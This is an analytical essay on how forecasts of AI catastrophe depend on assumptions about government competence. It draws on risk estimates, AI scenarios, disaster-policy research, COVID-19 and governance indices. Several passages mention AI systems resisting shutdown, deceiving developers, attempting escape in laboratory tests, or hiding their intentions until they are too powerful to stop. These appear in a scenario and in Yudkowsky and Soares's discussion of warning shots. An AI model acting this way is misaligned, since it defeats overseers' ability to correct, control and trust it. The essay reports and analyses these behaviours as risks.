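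The individual medians are also less exact than they look in the table. When the superforecasters estimated the probability of all six premises together, their median was 1%, five times the product of their separate answers. They also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. Part of the difference comes from the later deadline and the assumption that AGI arrives. But multiplying the probabilities of several steps can also make an estimate too low if forecasters forget to assume at each step that all the earlier ones have happened.

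Nate Soares made government's part, or at least society's, much more explicit. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* praised the report as clear and well reasoned but put his own estimate of the risk above 77%. He expected civilization to respond so incompetently that it could well fail even if alignment turned out not to be very hard, and he did not expect it to respond adequately to warning shots. He also thought that only a narrow range of AI systems would be capable enough to frighten people badly but still weak enough to stop. Because that last point is about AI capabilities, a reader who thinks better of governments than Soares does might still agree with it, and would then expect governments to have few chances to act on a warning.

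*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to the chain itself. It argues that the report should ask how people would reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how they would avoid a catastrophe, and that the report's framing may bias its risk estimates downward. The difference matters for government because stopping one dangerous system does not prevent someone from building another. A government with a 95% chance of containing each of ten unrelated incidents would have about a 40% chance of failing at least once. A reader therefore needs to check whether a probability of containment covers one incident or the whole period.

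All these figures are now old. Carlsmith had raised his total to more than 10% by May 2022, before the superforecasters finished. The first premise in particular looks dated, since Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI scenarios, said in July 2026 that his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. Setting that premise to 100% and keeping the others unchanged raises Carlsmith's original total to 7.9% and the superforecasters' to 0.26%. But if AI arrives decades earlier than they expected, governments will have had less time to prepare for it, so a careful update would also change the disempowerment figure.

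### Scenarios with a scripted government

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo and his colleagues in 2025, splits into two endings after researchers at the leading American company find evidence that their best AI is misaligned. In one, the company slows down and shuts the system off. In the other, development continues and humanity is eventually wiped out. Each ending describes what the writers think could follow from a decision. Having two endings does not imply that each has a 50% chance, or that American officials are as likely to choose well as badly.

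The team later helped produce another scenario, written in early 2026, in which several companies compete. It differs from *AI 2027* in two main ways. Two American rivals are only a month behind the leading developer, and the misaligned AI resists when people try to shut it down. The smaller changes are that alignment is slightly easier, AI matters more as a tool of persuasion and manipulation, and the US government reacts "somewhat more competently".

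Few scenario writers state an assumption about government competence that openly. But readers can't tell how much it affected the outcome, because four other things changed too. Easier alignment and a better government would both tend to make the world safer, while an AI that fights back would tend to make it more dangerous. To isolate the effect of competence, the writers would need two versions of the story that differed only in how well officials did their jobs, and preferably many such pairs, since the outcome of a single story can depend on one lucky decision.

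The notes to the scenario contain more assumptions about government than the list of changes does. In the scenario, the methods for verifying an international agreement work only because people had invested in them beforehand. The author found it hard to predict whether the agreement would hold, and wrote the version in which it does largely because that was easier to model. The agreement's success is therefore not evidence that such agreements tend to succeed. The writers also kept the year 2027 to avoid changing too much at once, although it was not their median date for superhuman AI.

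The assumption is easier to find in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*. Its five core scenarios vary in how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is, and each has a section of assumptions where a reader can look for what governments are expected to do. The scenarios have ten endings in total. As with *AI 2027*, counting the good endings would not give the probability of a good outcome.

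### A checklist, applied to Plan A

The AI Futures Project presents *AI 2040* (2026) as a recommendation for what governments should do, not a prediction of what they will do. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, each can verify what the other is doing, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15% even with Plan A.

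| Question to ask | Answer for the 15% |
|---|---|
| What is the outcome? | "Total catastrophe", which could be broader than extinction |
| Does the number assume present policy, an expected response or a fixed storyline? | A fixed storyline, in which Plan A happens |
| How likely is that policy? | 5–20% for Plan A or something like it, according to its writers |
| Which governments have to act? | The United States and China first, then every country with a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain |
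| Are competence, will and time separate? | No. Leaders agree, verification works, and researchers gain about a decade |
| Is there a comparison figure? | Only a loose one. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AIs would turn on people under current conditions |
| How old is it? | July 2026 |

The chance of fairly competent governments could be higher than the 5–20% chance of Plan A, because even very capable governments could fail to make the deal if they distrusted each other or preferred to race. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favorable review, describes the plan's broad outlines as close to what "fairly competent governments" would do, but the plan also requires governments to want a deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the plan depends on a joint regime with China, which Washington seeks after realizing that it has no control while the race continues. This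 realization changes what Washington wants more than how competent it is.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked for a list of the plan's political assumptions. The commenter thought the plan required American leaders to accept by 2028 that AI policy and rivalry with China were inseparable. The commenter also argued that the government might take over the AI companies, a possibility the plan seemed to leave out. This omission matters because participants in the IAPS workshop gave a government-led project about a one in three chance under their assumptions.

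A reader can also use the table to make a rough estimate of the total risk of catastrophe. If "more likely than not" means a 60% risk without Plan A, the total is about 58% when Plan A has a 5% chance and 51% when it has a 20% chance. These totals still do not isolate the effect of government competence, because the 15% risk under Plan A assumes a deal that works. Suppose instead that leaders have already signed a deal, but their inspectors have only an even chance of being able to enforce it, and that an unenforceable deal is no better than none. The risk would then be 37.5%, and all of the difference from 15% would come from doubts about whether governments could do what they had agreed to do.

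## Whether forecasters expect too little or too much of governments

Before looking at any particular agency, a forecaster needs a rough expectation of how governments respond to new dangers. Some writers think that forecasts of disaster are usually too gloomy because they leave out the action the danger will provoke. Others think that governments seldom act before a disaster, and that nobody would be left to act after the worst kind of AI disaster. Most of the evidence on both sides is about political will, meaning whether governments try to deal with a danger. Less of it is about whether they succeed, so the evidence can't settle how competent a forecaster should expect them to be.

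### Whether danger provokes action

"Sleepwalk bias" is the tendency to predict that people will let a disaster happen when they would in fact act to prevent it. The philosopher Stefan Schubert introduced the term in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). Marx, for example, predicted that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution. Later forecasters predicted environmental disasters and resource shortages, and in the 1990s many people feared that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Schubert thought that most or all of these dangers could have become catastrophes if people had not worked hard to prevent them.

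He suggested two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. People also switch between predicting what will happen and warning about what will happen if nobody acts. A prediction of disaster is more alarming than a warning, because people expect somebody to respond to a warning. Experts who want action therefore have a reason to predict disaster outright, and if that action follows, their prediction fails.

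A forecast that affects its own outcome can still be accurate. Suppose the risk of some disaster is 20% if forecasters raise no alarm, and each percentage point of risk they publish prompts action that lowers the actual risk by half a point. Publishing 20% would then lower the risk to 10%, making the forecast wrong, while publishing 13.3% would lower it to 13.3%, making the forecast right. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends the simpler remedy of publishing conditional forecasts with and without a response.

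Schubert considered the bias a reason to be somewhat less worried, but one that other reasons could outweigh. He also thought that people who study existential risk might already have corrected for it, or even overcorrected. When a commenter brought up the cartoonist Scott Adams's "law" that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming, Schubert replied that he was not claiming anything so strong.

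Schubert's counterexamples were the financial crisis, climate change and the First World War. The financial crisis was hard to see coming. Climate change was visible, but voters had more immediate concerns and each country could leave the work to others. In 1914, conflict between states made the war harder to prevent. He added that people are also more likely to sleepwalk when a catastrophe arrives too fast or when the problem is technically harder than they first thought. He listed human-level AI as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe.

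The bias is probably real, but nobody knows how large it is. Schubert chose his examples by hand, and one commenter pointed out that a proper test would need a representative sample of past warnings, which would be hard to collect. It can also be hard to tell whether people averted a disaster or it was never going to happen.

In November 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett made a similar argument about AI. He objected to stories in which humanity barely reacts as AI becomes more dangerous. In one, someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had already called that reaction implausible, because people understand oil spills, whereas this harm would come from a new, poorly understood technology that was getting more powerful every year.

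Barnett pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, the British AI safety summit, hearings in Congress and a statement on extinction risk signed by leading scientists. All this had happened while AI was still fairly harmless. He expected AI to improve noticeably over years, giving people time to study each model's failures, and he expected regulation to become stricter as they did. He estimated a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models, such as questioning a model after altering its weights.

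Barnett himself stressed that strong regulation can still be badly aimed. In 1998, Congress passed a copyright law that made it illegal to get around digital locks, even when nobody was infringing a copyright. Some critics think the law discouraged cryptography research around the world while doing little to stop piracy. Barnett worried more about hasty, poorly designed AI rules than about a lack of them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was more pessimistic. He doubted that governments would ever require tests that could catch an AI deliberately hiding its goals.

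Suppose a forecaster estimates a 20% risk of catastrophe without regulation, an 8% risk with well-aimed regulation, and a 90% chance that governments will regulate strongly. If strong regulation were always well aimed, the total risk would be 9.2%. If it were well aimed only half the time and otherwise useless, the total would be 14.6%. Barnett's evidence from 2023 supports the 90% estimate, which is mostly about governments' will to regulate. It is much less informative about how often strong regulation would be well aimed, which depends mostly on competence.

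### Warnings and second chances

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect much less of governments. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they discuss warning shots, harmful or alarming AI events short of catastrophe that could prompt governments to act. They note that AI systems had already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests. People had once argued that such behavior would make the world take notice, but the response was "more or less, a collective shrug".

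They think people shrug off such warnings partly because of how the warnings arrive. The AI tries to escape in only a small fraction of tests, in a contrived setting, and may just be playing a role. When a later model tries a little harder, the behavior is no longer new. An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, does not destroy a tenth of the planet. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes a related point by the writer Gwern, that a warning shot is a conclusion and not an observation. One official may see a warning in an incident that another considers a bug engineers can easily fix.

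Even if everyone took a disaster seriously, they could draw the wrong lesson from it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating biological weapon. AI companies might then argue that they must hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics, or that a smarter model would have recognized the terrorist's request and refused it. They point out that after the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A shock gives power to whoever has a plan ready, so Yudkowsky and Soares want people to prepare a plan for halting superintelligence before one happens.

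*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* also argues that each group of powerful people expects another to solve the problem. It describes policymakers who think the companies have AI under control, and people at AI companies who think regulation will fix it. Google's chief executive, whose company is building the technology, called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but argued, like Schubert, that a higher risk would make humanity more likely to rally. Schubert had also warned that optimistic predictions can defeat themselves too.

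Yudkowsky and Soares's most important claim has little to do with government. They think that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could learn from. By contrast, after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers worked out the probable causes and fixed them, and six of the seven missions they later sent to land on the moon succeeded. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, even an excellent government would have to succeed without first learning from a real failure.

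The likelihood of government reform depends heavily on the number of warnings. If a government has a 30% chance of reforming adequately after each warning, and the warnings are independent, its chance of having reformed is 30% after one warning and 83% after five. Someone who expects no usable warnings can rely only on governments acting in advance. A forecaster could therefore agree with Schubert about how people behave in general and with Yudkowsky and Soares about AI. Independence is doubtful, however, because whatever blocked reform after one warning may still block it after the next.

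### When disasters lead to reform

Political scientists have studied this question using disasters unrelated to AI. They call an event that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, relatively rare, and harmful or a sign of possible harm. By his definition, the harm also falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. He called such events "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much one will change the political agenda.

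In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) write in *During Disaster* that the spill broke a years-long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year and substantially changed how the country prevents and responds to spills. The harm was visible, and nobody doubted which ship had caused it.

School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but don't often change policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on very divisive issues, each side promotes its own account of the problem and the solution, partly to keep its opponents' account off the agenda. More attention can then lead to more argument without more reform. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a series of AI incidents to wear down resistance. Other research they cite finds that policy tends to change after several similar events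 rather than just one, so repetition helps on some issues, probably those where people agree on what went wrong.

A new law is also weak evidence that a government has learned anything, because many laws passed after a disaster only give more money to existing programs. DeLeo and colleagues examined the eleven COVID-19 laws that Congress enacted between March and August 2020. The laws funded relief, testing and treatment and loosened the rules of existing programs, but none was designed to prevent another pandemic. The study ended during the pandemic, and DeLeo and colleagues thought Congress would probably reform public health afterward.

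Governments sometimes prepare before a disaster. Bird flu spread slowly to people over several years in the 2000s, and although the feared pandemic never came, the threat led American policymakers to reconsider how they organized public health emergencies and who would be liable for harm from vaccines. This example supports Schubert, but DeLeo and colleagues note that such preparations mostly help governments cope with a hazard and do little to prevent it. Coping may be enough for an outbreak, but it probably would not be if a superintelligence escaped human control.

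The research is a better guide to when governments will act than to whether they will act well. Birkland (2018) finds it appealing to think that focusing events speed up policies aimed at the real problem, but says the idea needs careful consideration. The cases are also mostly American, and none involves a technology that changes as fast as AI.

### The pandemic as a test run

In 2020, several people who worried about existential risk treated the pandemic as a small rehearsal for one. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, published that June, found that governments had planned as badly as its author expected but had reacted more strongly than expected. It called this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, after a Terry Pratchett joke meaning "we who are about to die don't want to". It argued that governments and individuals have a strong short-term aversion to danger that does not depend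 on planning and fades when the danger does.

The essay's evidence was a set of predictions that proved too pessimistic. On March 1, one well-regarded member of the LessWrong forum had predicted 190 to 760 million deaths. By June, forecasters at Good Judgment gave only a 1% chance of more than 80 million. British behavioral scientists had been nearly certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown, but people obeyed it better than expected. In countries without a coordinated response, the average number of people each patient infected stayed close to one. The essay attributed this to people staying home when cases rose and going out again when they fell.

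The essay acknowledged that part of the early pessimism came from data that overstated the disease's severity. But that mistake can't explain why so many people wrongly expected governments not to impose lockdowns.

According to the essay, the effect had limits. The late response would have worked very well if each patient had at first infected only 1.5 to two others, instead of three or four, but would have been hopeless if each had infected eight. In the essay's similar scenario for AI, years of ignored warnings are followed by a sudden panic and a ban on development, either just before the crisis or just too late.

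One reader replied that staying home had protected the person who did it as well as everyone else. Few AI risks work like that, since staying home wouldn't make a person much safer from a runaway AI. The reader's point also means that the strong reaction in 2020 came partly from individuals, so a forecaster should not credit all of it to governments.

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, was more pessimistic in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). She argued that the pandemic had given governments chances to learn from earlier problems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the danger was real, and that most institutions had wasted them. People often cite these same three advantages as reasons a slow takeoff would be safer. Governments had experience with SARS, a related disease, but did not adapt its lessons to a virus that spread without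 symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, many people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu".

SARS had been a warning, but the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Pandemic Ethics* (2020) notes that people outside professional epidemiology largely ignored it once the outbreak of 2002–4 was over. China's live animal markets stayed open, although even undergraduate textbooks mentioned the risk of another such outbreak.

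Yudkowsky and Soares later used COVID-19 in the same way. Scientists still dispute whether the virus leaked from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that even a small chance of a leak should have been enough to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, which few scientists do and which has had little benefit. In August 2025 such research was continuing largely unrestricted worldwide, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it.

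These readings of the pandemic mostly agree about what happened. Governments prepared badly and then took drastic steps that few people had thought possible. Optimists give more weight to the drastic steps, and pessimists to the lost months. Which matters more for AI depends on whether a late reaction would still work. The response in 2020 is the better guide if takeoff lasts months, but if it lasts years, the poor preparation before the pandemic is.

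Krakovna later noted, more hopefully, that governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. Practice seems to help when a new threat resembles the last one. But Canada and Britain had not become much better at choosing what to do. They imposed travel bans after Omicron was already spreading inside their borders, when officials had good reason to know that the bans would not work.

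### Slow institutions and the record by late 2026

Both camps can underestimate how long institutions take to change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. AI might find new drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators changed how they work. Kapoor and colleagues criticize both people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and people who want to keep existing institutions as they are.

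If they are right, governments will have more time than the speed of AI research suggests. The extra time helps with harms that spread as companies and public agencies adopt AI, but much less with an attacker or a runaway AI system, neither of which has to wait for a hospital or regulator to change its procedures. Governments are also slow institutions, so the obstacles that delay AI's effects could delay their response too.

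Kapoor and colleagues don't count on existing institutions to cope. They call for serious reform and for making society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm and recover from it. They consider resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so it is risky to rely on keeping them out of the wrong hands. Resilience matters to forecasters because it lowers the risk even when officials miss the early signs. For example, being able to run for a week without computers makes a hospital safer even if the cybersecurity agency performs poorly.

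By late 2026, governments were paying attention, as Barnett had predicted, but much of the strong regulation he expected had not arrived. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The incident-reporting rules in California and the European Union are much weaker than the tests for deception Barnett described. His deadline is 2035, so the prediction could still come true.

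The American response was no longer a "collective shrug" either. After the Hugging Face hack, members of both parties backed the AI Kill Switch Act, which addressed loss of control fairly directly rather than some unrelated problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares had feared. But it was not yet law, and it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. The record so far is reason to expect governments to pay attention quickly and adopt binding rules slowly, but it offers little evidence about whether officials would use a new power well.

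### Choosing a starting expectation

Four features of a threat can help a forecaster decide where to start.

| Feature | Expect more of governments if | Expect less if |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The harm builds up over years | The harm unfolds in hours or days |
| Visibility | Officials and the public can both see it | Only the developer has the evidence, or experts dispute what it means |
| Repetition | Smaller, similar harms come first | The first serious failure could be the last |
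| Attribution | Investigators can show that AI was responsible, and people agree on the remedy | AI's part is hidden, or each side blames something different |

Cyberattacks are frequent and visibly damaging, so governments get plenty of practice responding to them, and they can repair a network before they know whether AI was involved. An AI-aided epidemic would also be visible, but *Warning shots for AI existential risk* questions whether people would attribute it to AI. If they did not, governments might improve their vaccines but do nothing about AI models. The essay also warns that a severe pandemic could keep governments busy while AI development continued at nearly the same speed.

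Loss of control could fall at either end of the table. Governments will have chances to learn if AI improves gradually and weaker systems misbehave in ways that resemble the final danger, but they may have none if a system can hide its intentions until it is too powerful to stop. A seizure of power could be slow and entirely visible and still provoke no effective response, because supporters of the people behind it would deny that anything was wrong. In that respect it resembles the argument over school shootings more than an oil spill.

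When a threat has all four favorable features, a forecaster can reasonably start by assuming that governments will try to deal with it, and focus on whether the responsible agencies can. When it has none, it is safer to start by counting only the preparations governments have already made.

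## Measuring how competent a government is now

Nobody publishes a competence score for the agencies that would respond to an AI crisis. Forecasters can use scores for whole governments or audits of single agencies. The audits are more relevant but cover fewer countries. The COVID-19 pandemic offers a rough test of such scores, because researchers had rated nearly every country's preparedness shortly before it began.

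### Three scores for whole governments

Government Effectiveness, one of the World Bank's six Worldwide Governance Indicators, measures perceptions of public services, the civil service, how well the government makes and carries out policy, and how credible its commitments are (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*). The World Bank compiles it from existing surveys of households and businesses and existing ratings by experts at development banks, nonprofits and commercial firms. By the paper's counts, about 40% of the observations behind the indicator since 1996 come from commercial firms, which mostly rate countries for investors.

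A statistical model then treats each source as an imperfect signal of a quality that nobody can observe directly, and gives more weight to sources with less estimated error. The weights hardly matter, since weighting all sources equally produced scores that had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the published ones. Each score comes with a 90% margin of error. In 2024, those margins were small enough to separate a little over 60% of country pairs across the six indicators. A forecaster should check whether two countries' ranges overlap before treating one government as better than the other.

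The model treats agreement between sources as a sign of accuracy, so its margins of error are too narrow if the sources share a mistake. For example, if experts everywhere overrate a country because of its reputation, their agreement narrows the margin even though the score is too high.

The latest edition appeared in December 2025, with data up to 2024. According to the World Bank's *WDI Quarterly Update* (2026), it replaced percentile ranks with a fixed scale from 0 to 100. The new scores therefore aren't comparable with the 60th percentile that Fukuyama quoted for China. The World Bank warns that the scores are often too coarse to guide particular reforms.

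Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, aim to measure state capacity rather than opinions of government. They define it as the ability to perform the core functions of a modern state, such as defense, keeping order and raising revenue. They deliberately left out the effects of government action on society, because a state that chooses not to use its power can look the same as one that has none. Their measure therefore suits a forecaster who wants to separate competence from political will better than most measures do.

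Their model combines 21 indicators of a state's ability to tax, use force and administer. It estimates the single underlying quality that best accounts for all of them, with a range of uncertainty for each country and year. The version on Our World in Data (2023), still the one available in July 2026, covers 177 countries from 1960 to 2015. It has no current score for any country, but its long run of years makes it useful for studying how capable states handled past crises.

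The *Blavatnik Index of Public Administration 2024*, from the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, is the easiest of the three to break down into its components. This edition, the latest, uses 82 measurements from 17 sources, including expert opinion, official statistics and governments' assessments of themselves. The researchers rescaled each measurement so that the lowest of 120 countries got 0 and the highest got 1. They then averaged the measurements into 16 themes, the themes into four domains, and the domains into one score, giving equal weight at each step. Each country also gets a grade from A to D, which shows how much data it has and is not a margin of error. The researchers advise against reading much into small differences.

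| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Overall rank of 120 | Joint 9th | Joint 6th | Joint 51st |
| Strategy and leadership | Joint 5th | Joint 7th | Joint 53rd |
| Public policy | 10th | 3rd | Joint 42nd |
| National delivery | Joint 22nd | Joint 14th | Joint 40th |
| People and processes | Joint 14th | Joint 10th | 81st |
| Data grade | C | C | D |

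Crisis and risk management is one of the 16 themes and determines only a sixteenth of the overall score. Britain and South Korea share first place in it. The United States is far ahead of China overall, but in this theme China shares ninth place and the United States is not in the top twelve. This is weak evidence that China handles crises better, because the theme consists of one measurement of disaster planning and five of cybersecurity, all from governments' self-assessments. The cybersecurity figures date from 2020.

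The researchers found no suitable worldwide data on how well departments work together. This is a serious gap for forecasting AI crises, because Mengesha and colleagues found coordination useful in almost all of their scenarios. Income per person accounts for about 70% of the variation in the index's scores, so anyone who tests such an index against a crisis has to check that it adds information beyond how rich each country is.

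### Audits of single agencies

Auditors examine an agency's records, interview its staff and sometimes test its systems. Readers can learn things from their reports that they can't learn from any national score. But auditors don't usually combine their findings into a score, and their reports have no margin of error or annual edition.

In March 2024, for example, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on how the cybersecurity agency CISA protects industrial control systems, the computers that run power plants, pipelines and water works. CISA had four federal employees and five contractors to hunt for threats to these systems and respond to attacks on them. Officials told the auditors that this was not enough to handle significant attacks in several places at once. A forecaster worried about AI-aided attacks on power grids can use this finding directly, after checking the team's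 current size.

Audits can also contradict a good score. *Government cyber resilience*, a January 2025 report by Britain's National Audit Office, described independent tests of 58 critical government computer systems that had found significant gaps in their defenses. Departments were also running at least 228 outdated systems without knowing how vulnerable they were to attack. About one in three cybersecurity jobs in central government was vacant or filled by temporary staff. Yet Britain came joint first for crisis and risk management in the Blavatnik index, mostly because of its cybersecurity score. The index covers national laws and strategies as well as government computers, but where it overlaps with the tests, the tests are much better evidence than a questionnaire that officials filled in about themselves.

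Auditors tend to look where they expect trouble, and they write about what needs fixing. A forecaster who reads only audits will probably come to think that every agency is incompetent. Comparing similar audits of several agencies helps, as does looking for specific facts, such as the number of trained staff, that don't depend on the auditor's tone. Coverage is also uneven across countries. The American and British audit offices report to their legislatures and publish most of their work, while China's audit office is part of the government it audits.

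### What COVID-19 showed about preparedness scores

The Global Health Security Index was designed to measure how prepared countries are for epidemics and pandemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it in October 2019, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, with research by the Economist Intelligence Unit. They scored each of 195 countries out of 100 by using public documents to answer 140 questions, on subjects ranging from laboratories to emergency plans.

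The United States came first with a score of 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. The average was 40.2, and China came 51st with 48.2. New Zealand was 35th and Vietnam 50th, yet by the end of 2020 New Zealand had recorded 25 deaths from COVID-19 and Vietnam 35, while the United States had recorded about 350,000. Despite ranking first overall, the United States came 175th for access to healthcare and got the lowest possible mark for public confidence in government.

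Early statistical studies found that the problem extended beyond a few striking countries. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in the journal *Epidemiology & Infection*, compared index scores with deaths per million people up to July 1, 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths, with a correlation of 0.31. After adjusting for other differences between countries, the researchers found no clear relationship between the index and deaths, while each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 10% more deaths. The index was also a poor predictor of how quickly a country would detect its first case. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) likewise found that it did not predict how members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, responded to the pandemic.

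These comparisons were biased against the index in two ways. Countries with high scores tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people. High-scoring countries also tend to count deaths better, so a poorly prepared country could appear to have done well because it did not count most of its deaths.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) corrected for both problems in *BMJ Global Health*. They compared estimates of each country's excess deaths (deaths above the number expected without a pandemic) with the total its age structure would predict. After they adjusted for national income, countries with higher scores had lower death rates, with a coefficient of −0.21 (95% confidence interval −0.35 to −0.08). That estimate is about three times its standard error, which for roughly 150 to 190 countries corresponds to a correlation of a little over 0.2 between higher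 scores and better performance.

That result is encouraging for the index but not very secure, because it depended on one set of excess-death estimates, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When the researchers used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead, the link did not hold up. Several of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which publishes the index.

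A larger study had reached a less favorable conclusion the year before. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), published in *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators examined 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They found that preparedness indexes had no meaningful association with either the infection rate or the share of infected people who died. Age accounted for about 47% of the variation between countries in the share who died.

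Trust was a better predictor of infection rates, which were lower in countries where people trusted the government and especially where they trusted each other. If the relationship were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13% (uncertainty range 6–18%). Doing the same for trust between people would have reduced them by about 40% (24–51%).

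Trust matters in an epidemic because officials need millions of people to stay home, report symptoms and accept vaccines. It would matter much less if officials had to persuade a dozen cloud companies to switch off some servers. A forecaster might use surveys of trust for biological scenarios and ignore them for most loss-of-control scenarios. The number of deaths in an epidemic is also a poor measure of what officials did, because it depends on the public's behavior too.

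*Covid-19 mortality is negatively associated with test number and government effectiveness* (Liang, Tseng and colleagues, 2020) compared the World Bank's Government Effectiveness indicator with deaths per 100 confirmed cases in 169 countries. A one-unit increase in the indicator, on the study's scale, went with about 4% fewer deaths per case. The researchers adjusted for how much each country tested, but deaths per confirmed case is still a weak measure of success, because a country that finds many mild infections looks better on it even if just as many people die.

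### A plan for a different pandemic

Britain ranked first in the world for rapid response in the 2019 index, with 91.9 out of 100. It had a national pandemic strategy, years of experience in emergency planning and a published register of risks. The index was based on public documents, which recorded all three.

The strategy dated from 2011 and was about influenza. It assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the deaths. Officials had made little preparation for lockdowns or for testing and tracing on a huge scale. The National Risk Register of 2017 did list new infectious diseases separately from influenza. It estimated that an influenza pandemic could kill up to 750,000 people in Britain, and a new infectious disease up to 100. More than 200,000 people there eventually died with COVID-19.

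In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by a retired judge, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It called the government's 2011 pandemic strategy outdated and not adaptable enough. The government had not tested the strategy properly and all but abandoned it once the virus arrived. A large influenza exercise in 2016, called Cygnus, had produced 22 lessons, but by June 2020 officials had fully acted on only eight.

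A better plan would not have fixed everything. The inquiry's second report, in November 2025, criticized the government's decisions as too little and too late. It cited modeling which estimated that locking down one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave, nearly half the total. That figure is imprecise, but it suggests that a lot could depend on how quickly a government decides to act, which the index barely measured.

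A forecaster can test an AI emergency plan by trying it on a crisis its writers did not have in mind. If a plan assumes that the developer will report a runaway model, for example, the forecaster can ask what officials would do if the developer stayed silent. Forecasters should test China's national emergency plan, which includes AI, in the same way.

Britain has since improved how it checks its preparations. Mengesha and colleagues report that its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and that for the first time a team looked for flaws in the results. But the national risk assessment still leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, and those that officials consider less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. These limits could exclude some of the AI dangers that forecasters worry about most.

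### How far a weak predictor should move a forecast

Scores like these still contain some information, and the question is how much of it to use. Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which a country is above or below average, and let $r$ be the correlation between the index and performance in a crisis. If the relationship is roughly linear, then

$$\text{expected } z_{\text{performance}} = r \times z_{\text{index}}$$

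With a correlation of 0.3, a country two standard deviations above average on the index should be expected to perform 0.6 standard deviations above average in a crisis. The index would explain only 9% of the variation in performance (0.3 squared), so the country could do much better or worse than that. If performance follows a normal distribution, the country would still have about a one in four chance of doing worse than average.

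Suppose, for example, that there is a 10% chance of a dangerous AI event and that an average government has a 50% chance of containing it, so the risk of catastrophe is 5%. Suppose also that each standard deviation of better performance raises the chance of containment by ten percentage points. A forecaster who took the index at face value would give the highly rated country a 70% chance of containing the event, which lowers the risk to 3%. With the discount, the chance of containment is 56% and the risk is 4.4%. For a country two standard deviations below average, the discounted risk is only 5.6%.

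A correlation of 0.3 is probably too high. The favorable pandemic study implies a figure closer to 0.2, and the *Lancet* study implies less. Errors in counting deaths may have hidden part of a real relationship, which is a reason not to use zero. The 0.31 that Haider and colleagues found doesn't belong in the formula, because in their study higher scores went with more deaths.

An AI crisis also differs from a pandemic. If government performance in the two had a correlation of 0.5, and the index predicted performance in an AI crisis only through performance in a pandemic, the index's correlation with performance in an AI crisis would be 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. The highly rated country's risk would then be 4.7%, hardly different from the average country's. Nobody knows the real correlation between performance in the two, but it is probably higher for an AI-aided epidemic than for a runaway model.

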